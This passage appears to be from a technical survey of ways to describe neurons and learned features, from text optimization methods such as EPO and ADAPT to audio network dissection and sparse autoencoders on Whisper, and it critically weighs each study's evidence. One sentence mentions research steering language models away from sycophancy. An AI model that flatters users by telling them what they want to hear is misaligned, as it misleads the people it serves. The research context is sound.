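The strongest evidence for EPO comes from a neuron in layer 10 that responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times and found that the neuron also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if". A researcher would have to scan an enormous amount of text to find these. The combinations also suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. At equal fluency, EPO's texts activated the neuron more than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of real text.

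But Thompson and colleagues warn that this description holds only for activations above 5. Below that, many unrelated texts excite the neuron. The maxima from the 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who ran the search only once might have missed the "example" pattern.

Text that strongly activates a neuron can leave the neuron's function unclear. For another neuron, in layer 3, EPO again reached a higher activation than the best real example, but its texts contained words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what the neuron does.

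They also ran EPO on random directions in the model's activations. There is no reason to think these directions represent anything in particular, but EPO found texts that excited them too. When the texts had to be reasonably fluent, they excited the directions about as much as the best texts in 100 million tokens of real text, or slightly less. So a fluent text that strongly excites its target doesn't show that the target has a meaning. Similarly, a speech generator can return speech for a neuron that detects loudness.

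More recent work mostly targets features from sparse autoencoders, which are more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) collects 205 such features and extends EPO in two ways. One version asks GPT-4o to rewrite the texts every 50 rounds. The other, called inpainting, keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model fill in much of the rest. The paper compares activations on 102 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B for texts within a fixed range of fluency, scaled so that 1 equals the strongest activation found in a large collection of real text.

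| Method | Mean activation |
|---|---|
| EPO with inpainting | 3.79 |
| EPO with GPT-4o | 3.56 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| Real examples | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 |

The advantage over real examples is clear, but the improvement over plain EPO is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The fluency standard is also loose. It allows a cross-entropy of up to 9 (a perplexity of about 8,100), whereas Thompson and colleagues treated texts below 6 (about 400) as resembling ordinary text. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed well with human fluency ratings on a sample, but note that it favours generic sentences and repeated words.

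Some optimized texts did correct an explanation. Real examples suggested that one feature responds to recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading description on the website Neuronpedia. GPT-4o was misled when given that description and the published examples, but the search showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". Graham and colleagues point out that even a shortcut can be informative, because it can show that a feature really does respond to a particular word instead of an idea.

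*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested whether fluent texts explain a feature better than gibberish and found no evidence that they do. Three raters, one of them an author, scored texts for 60 features from 1 ("no discernible pattern") to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the real examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG didn't significantly change the ratings, and in a separate test heavier penalties lowered the activation. Raters gave GCG's texts higher scores when the texts activated the feature more strongly (correlation 0.645).

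This is the opposite of the result for MACO's images, where the more readable versions excited the neuron less. A likely reason is that tokens already act as a prior. An image optimizer can raise the activation with speckle, and Baeumel and colleagues' optimizer could raise it with vectors far from any word, but GCG can only use tokens the model was trained on. If a feature responds to magnets, the surest way to excite it may be to include the word "magnet", regardless of the surrounding text.

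Before rating the texts, participants saw the feature's real examples and an explanation written by the researchers, so they were judging whether a text fitted a pattern they already knew. The listeners who saw the spoken command before rating a recording of it were in the same position. The ratings therefore don't show that people could learn what a feature detects from the text alone. The researchers had also added ten features with especially high activations, which could have strengthened the correlation.

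ADAPT, the paper's new method, starts from several separate groups of texts proposed by the language model, then improves each group with swaps. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features, and its texts received better ratings. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, which seems to contradict *ContextBench*. Fluency limits don't fully explain the disagreement, because EPO also scored higher than GCG in *ContextBench* without them, by 3.33 to 2.18. The set-up probably matters too, since Cardoso and colleagues let GCG improve six texts independently and counted the best, while EPO's six tended to become variations on one text.

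The search is unreliable even when it is limited to real tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in real text. The gradient also predicted poorly which token swaps would help, although the largest improvements tended to come from the swaps it ranked highest.

For some purposes, an input only needs to excite its target. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) searches for fluent prompts that steer a language model away from unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These prompts succeed if the behaviour changes, even if nobody understands why they work. An explanation of a neuron, however, has to help someone predict how the neuron will respond to other texts. Borowski and colleagues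 tested such predictions for images, but none of these studies of text ran a comparable test.

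## Describing neurons by many real inputs, or by learned features

Unlike an optimal input, real inputs are realistic by definition, and a researcher can show as many of them as it takes to describe a neuron. In the simpler kind of image test, people also predicted a channel's response better from photographs than from optimized images. But researchers often keep only the few strongest examples, which can miss a neuron's other meanings just as an optimal input does.

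### Examples from the whole range of activations

A researcher can instead divide the range of activations into bands and draw examples at random from each. Suppose 10,000 clips activate a neuron at levels between 0 and 5, with 9,000 of them below 1 and 20 above 4. Ten clips from each of five bands would let a listener compare weak, moderate and strong responses. But equal samples would also make strong responses look as common as weak ones, so the researcher should report the number of clips in each band.

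Sadov's search tool for Whisper works similarly. The user sets a maximum activation, and the tool finds the strongest responses below it. According to the notes to its code, *FREUD* (under Sadov's username, ksadov), the most negative activations of the first 50 neurons seem to follow the same pattern of phonemes as the most positive ones. A list of the clips with the highest activations would not have shown this, but the match may come from the small negative outputs that GELU produces around a peak.

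Examples from every band can reveal a second meaning, but they don't isolate what makes the neuron activate. If birds always appear on branches, adding weaker examples of birds on branches won't show whether the neuron responds to the birds or the branches. Listening also takes a long time. One audio network discussed below has 36,864 neurons, and playing 50 two-second clips for each would take about 1,000 hours.

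### Averaging responses to groups of sounds

Krug and Stober reversed the question. Instead of choosing a neuron and looking for inputs that excite it, they chose a group of inputs, such as all recordings of one phoneme, and measured how every neuron responds to it. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* extends their 2018 averaging method from spectrograms to the hidden layers. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* refines it the following year. A profile of one layer takes five steps:

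1. Record the layer's activations for each stretch of speech, and the gradient of the predicted letter's score with respect to them.
2. Find the moment when the activation multiplied by the size of the gradient is greatest, and move it to the centre.
3. Average the aligned activations over the group, then subtract the average over all groups.
4. Average the gradients over the group and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.
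5. Multiply the two results.

For example, if a neuron's activation averages 3 for "t" and 1 over all the data, the difference is 2. If its rescaled gradient is 0.1, its value in the profile is only 0.2, because the neuron has little effect on the prediction even though it responds to "t".

The method doesn't require anyone to interpret inputs or profiles, because a computer can measure the distance between any two profiles and group the phonemes that a layer treats alike. To examine single neurons, a researcher can rank them by the total size of their values in a profile. In the second layer, the 2020 paper optimized one input for the five neurons most responsive to the vowel in "cat". That input had high intensities near 700 and 1,900 Hz, the same bands as in the average of real recordings. Agreement between two such different methods is more convincing than either result alone, but the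 optimized inputs for deeper layers were too unnatural for this check.

The 2021 paper tested the grouping on a network whose first five layers had learned to predict phonemes before the rest learned to predict letters. Phonemes should therefore form their most distinct clusters in the fifth layer. The distinctness score rose sharply from the fourth layer to the fifth, but only under the two loosest of four limits on how far apart members of a cluster could be.

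A high score doesn't guarantee meaningful clusters either. In 2020, phonemes formed more distinct clusters than letters in the deeper layers. In 2021, on a different network trained on a smaller collection of speech, letters scored higher than phonemes in every layer except the last two. The researchers suspect that the letters' best score, in layer 5, came from "j", the rarest letter with only 160 examples, which stood apart from all the others. Phoneme clusters in that layer scored lower but made more sense, with "n" and "ng" in one cluster and "k", "p", "b" and "g" in another. The evidence that these networks organise speech by sound is therefore less consistent than it appeared from the 2020 scores.

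The profiles also show only differences between the groups a researcher chose to compare. If every group is a phoneme, the profile of a neuron that responds to breathing may show nothing useful. Neither paper switched off the neurons with high values to check whether the network depends on them.

### Automatic descriptions of audio neurons

*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automated much of the listening by using an audio captioning model to describe every clip in a collection. A language model then summarised what the captions had in common for the clips that activated a neuron most strongly, and did the same for those that activated it most weakly. The method deleted any point that appeared in both summaries, such as clear sound, because it didn't help explain what activated that particular neuron.

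A second version of the method chooses a label from a fixed list. It compares the neuron's activation on each clip with how closely the clip's caption matches each label. If the activation tends to be high when the caption resembles "dog" and low otherwise, the method chooses "dog". This version uses weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones.

Wu and colleagues first tested the labels on output neurons, whose correct labels are known, using three classifiers of 50 everyday sounds and a collection of 2,000 clips. The method labeled all 50 output neurons correctly in one network, AST, and 76% and 58% of them in two versions of another, BEATs. For 120 hidden neurons in AST, the researchers rated the descriptions themselves against five strongly activating clips, after crowdworkers gave unsatisfactory responses. The summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5 and the labels 3.24. These ratings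 measure how well a description fits a neuron's strongest examples, not the rest of its range.

For each of the 50 sound classes, such as "water drops", they also switched off every neuron whose summary mentioned that sound. The table shows the average change in the network's score for clips of that sound and for other clips.

| Network | Neurons switched off | Target sound | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
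| AST | 2,808 chosen by summary | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| AST | 3,000 at random | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| BEATs, all layers fine-tuned | 2,677 chosen by summary | −2.00 | −0.51 |
| BEATs, all layers fine-tuned | 3,000 at random | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, only the last layer trained on the classes | 2,906 chosen by summary | −0.65 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, only the last layer trained on the classes | 3,000 at random | −0.72 | −0.73 |

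In the first two networks, removing the chosen neurons lowered scores more for the sound in their summaries than for other sounds. This is causal evidence that the summaries carry some information. But the effect was not very selective in AST, where scores for other sounds fell almost two-thirds as much. When Wu and colleagues chose neurons by their labels instead, removing them from AST affected other sounds slightly more than the target. Because each test removed thousands of neurons, it can't show that any single description is correct.

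A description is also limited to what appears in the model-generated captions. If a neuron responds to a small drop in pitch but the captions read "a dog barking", the summary will probably be about dogs.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, avoided captions by using datasets with labels. They studied M2D, an audio network that learned to fill in hidden parts of its input without seeing any class labels. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For each neuron, they measured the share of clips in each class that produced any positive activation, rescaled these shares to add up to one, and computed their entropy:

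H = −Σ p log p.

A neuron with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three classes has an entropy of about 0.64, and one that responds equally to all three has an entropy of about 1.10, so a low entropy means that a neuron favours a few classes. The measure gives weak and strong positive activations equal weight.

For each task, Kawamura and colleagues discarded the least active neurons, kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and then selected those with high activation rates for particular classes. In seven of eight datasets, every class had at least one such neuron, and in the eighth 98% did. In a network of the same design that learned from labelled sounds, the average was 87%. The coverage of almost every class is more informative than the discovery of some neurons, because the procedure always keeps a fixed percentage. A comparison with an untrained network would have helped.

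Many of these neurons responded to several classes. The neurons for coughing in one dataset overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in another dataset than with that dataset's neurons for coughing, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks. A class label can therefore hide the acoustic property that a neuron detects.

Ablation, which means switching neurons off, gave mixed results. When Kawamura and colleagues set 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech to zero, accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others. When they did the same to 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, they reported an improvement for country and pop. Switching off the same number of random neurons did not affect the music results and had smaller, scattered effects on the emotions. The selected neurons clearly affect the output, but only the emotion result matches what one would expect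 from their labels.

Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, described neurons with short logical expressions, such as "bright and not rich". Their two classifiers receive 57 measurements of each three-second clip, such as its tempo and average energy, instead of a spectrogram. One classifier recognises five music genres with 94% accuracy, and the other recognises five instruments with 81% accuracy. They turned unusually low and high measurements into tags such as "soft", "loud", "dark" and "bright". For each neuron, they then searched for a combination of tags that fits clips that activate it above 60% of its maximum, but not clips that activate it below 20%.

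They tested each expression on other clips. An expression passed if at least half of the clips that fitted it activated the neuron above 60% of its maximum, and a second set of clips confirmed the difference statistically. Expressions passed for 7 of the 32 neurons examined in the genre classifier and 9 of the 32 in the instrument classifier.

This test can reject a description, which makes it stronger than asking whether the description sounds plausible. However, each percentage in the first stage is based on only ten clips, and the search excludes activations between 20% and 60% of the maximum, where a neuron might have another meaning. Two of the confirmed genre neurons also received the same expression, "pure and soft", so that expression doesn't explain how they differ. Das and Hitzler didn't switch any neurons off.

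### What happens when the dataset changes

All these methods can describe a neuron only in terms of the inputs they use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They searched 624,712 sentences from four sources for the ones that most activated neurons in BERT's last layer.

In text from a question-and-answer website, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets could easily have given the neuron a clear but wrong description.

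Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from a single source. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. But random directions in the layer, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns 82% of the time. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

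Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT's geometry. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the layer's space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they often share a topic, but the topic differs between regions. Mistakes by the people looking for patterns also contributed.

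Looking at a neuron's whole range of activations has limited benefit, because a trend across that range can still be specific to one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether words become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both.

A larger collection reduces this problem. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, ran 82 million sentences from six sources through BERT, kept the 10,000 that activated each neuron most, and automatically extracted common words and patterns. They argue that real sentences are easier to interpret than the artificial phrases of Poerner and colleagues. For one neuron, 82.2% of the 10,000 sentences came from social media, which supplied only about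 2% of the collection. Without those posts, the neuron would have received a different description. The 10,000 sentences are only the top 0.01% of the collection, so this approach still misses the middle of each neuron's activation range.

Optimization could help because it isn't limited to existing sentences. A search could combine a date with a song title, or look for strong responses to text that contains neither. But the text searches described earlier could also excite random directions, so optimization is no better than real examples at revealing that a target is meaningless. It is more useful for suggesting new inputs, which researchers can then compare with examples from several datasets.

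### From neurons to learned features

Random directions can look as meaningful as neurons, so there is no strong reason to treat the neuron as the natural unit of explanation. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units by rewriting a layer's activations h as a combination of learned features:

f = σ(Wh + b)
ĥ = Vf + c.

Here f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. The autoencoder learns W, b, V and c. The function σ sets most features to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while only a few features are active at once. There are usually many more features than neurons.

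The earlier example of superposition, in which features A, B and C shared two neurons, shows what this is meant to achieve. The optimal input for neuron 2 contained both A and B. An autoencoder that had learned the direction of A, (0.87, 0.5), could compute

f_A = ReLU(0.87 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2).

If an input contains the three features with strengths a, b and c, this is approximately ReLU(a − 0.5b − 0.5c). Under the same limits as before (no negative strengths, and squares that add up to 1), the maximum is at a = 1 and b = c = 0, so the optimal input for the learned feature contains only A.

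Sadov trained autoencoders on several versions of Whisper, starting with the list of numbers that one layer of the smallest version passes to the next. According to the notes to *FREUD*, the individual numbers have no recognisable meaning, but many of the learned features corresponded to sounds such as "m" and "i". With only 200 features, some still combined similar phonemes, such as "ch" and "sh".

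One feature responds to "th". When Sadov turned it down while Whisper transcribed a recording, "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. In the largest version of Whisper, turning up a feature that responds to pauses where a comma would be expected filled the transcript with commas. These experiments show that the features affect what Whisper writes, which neither an optimal input nor a list of clips can show. But Sadov reports each experiment on a single recording, and doesn't compare the result with the effect of changing other features. Sadov also mentions an ordinary neuron in the smallest version that responds before pauses where a comma belongs, so finding a recognisable feature doesn't always require an autoencoder.

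In 2026, Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders on a larger scale, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. They trained one for each of 12 layers in a version of Whisper and in HuBERT. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as its layer had numbers, with about 50 active at a time. They then trained a simple classifier to find the features that best predicted when Whisper would detect speech in a recording that had none. Pushing these features in the opposite direction reduced such errors by 70%, with almost no increase in wrongly transcribed words. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also applies autoencoders and steering to text that Whisper invents.

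This is stronger evidence of practical value than Sadov's single recordings, but it doesn't require anyone to know what the chosen features mean. Other results from the same study make it harder to regard each feature as one concept. When Aparin and colleagues retrained an autoencoder from a different random start, just over half of the features reappeared, judged by which recordings activated them. The features of Whisper and HuBERT didn't match. Erasing a concept required removing 19% to 27% of all features, far more than expected if each concept had its own feature. The researchers nevertheless regard this as effective separation.

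The features a researcher finds with an autoencoder depend on both the data used to train it and the data searched for examples. Using recorded speech, Sadov found mostly phonemes. After training an autoencoder for a large version of Whisper on general audio and searching a collection of everyday sounds, Sadov found features for laughter, coughing and keyboards. One feature responded to sirens and to the cries of animals and infants. It may detect a wailing quality that these sounds share, or it may mix unrelated sounds. The same uncertainty applies to polysemantic neurons.

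The features that Paek and colleagues studied in music generators are easier to check because pitch, loudness and timbre are measurable, so a researcher doesn't have to rely on how a few clips sound.

### Optimizing an input for a learned feature

A learned feature is a function of the input, just like a neuron, so a researcher can run activation maximization on it by maximizing the feature's activation instead of the neuron's. The gradient passes back through the autoencoder's first half and then through the network. If σ keeps only the k largest features, the chosen feature may be zero at the random starting input, which leaves no gradient to follow. Maximizing the weighted sum before σ avoids this.

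Researchers have done this most clearly with text, in studies by Graham and colleagues and by Cardoso and colleagues. Those studies showed that a clearer target did not make the search reliable or its results natural.

Aparin and colleagues interpreted their audio features with real recordings instead. They listened to the recordings that activated a feature most strongly, averaged the spectrograms of the moments when it was active, and had a language model summarise captions. Their averages are similar to Krug and Stober's, except that each average covers sounds that activate one feature.

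Autoencoders therefore reduce polysemanticity when they find the right directions, as in the example with A, B and C, but they do not eliminate the problem. Real autoencoders can still combine similar or unrelated sounds in one feature, and they can learn different features on each run. A feature can also be multifaceted, and a single optimal input will then blend its forms or leave some out.

The other half of the claim, that unrealistic and unreadable optima remain, is well founded. In the example, earlier layers compute a, b and c. An input may produce a = 1 without looking or sounding like A, and nothing in the autoencoder's training prevents this. An optimized spectrogram for the "th" feature could still be speckle. With real examples, the viewer would at least know to expect the hiss of a "th", and Gupta and colleagues thought such expectations made bursts of noise easy to recognise.

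The autoencoder provides one new check on the optimized sound. Because it learned to reconstruct activations from real recordings, a large difference between h and ĥ at the optimum would suggest that the sound produces activations unlike those from real recordings. A researcher could reject such results or penalize the difference in the objective. But a small difference wouldn't prove that the sound is natural, since the metamers of Feather and colleagues produced activations close to those of natural sounds and still sounded like noise.
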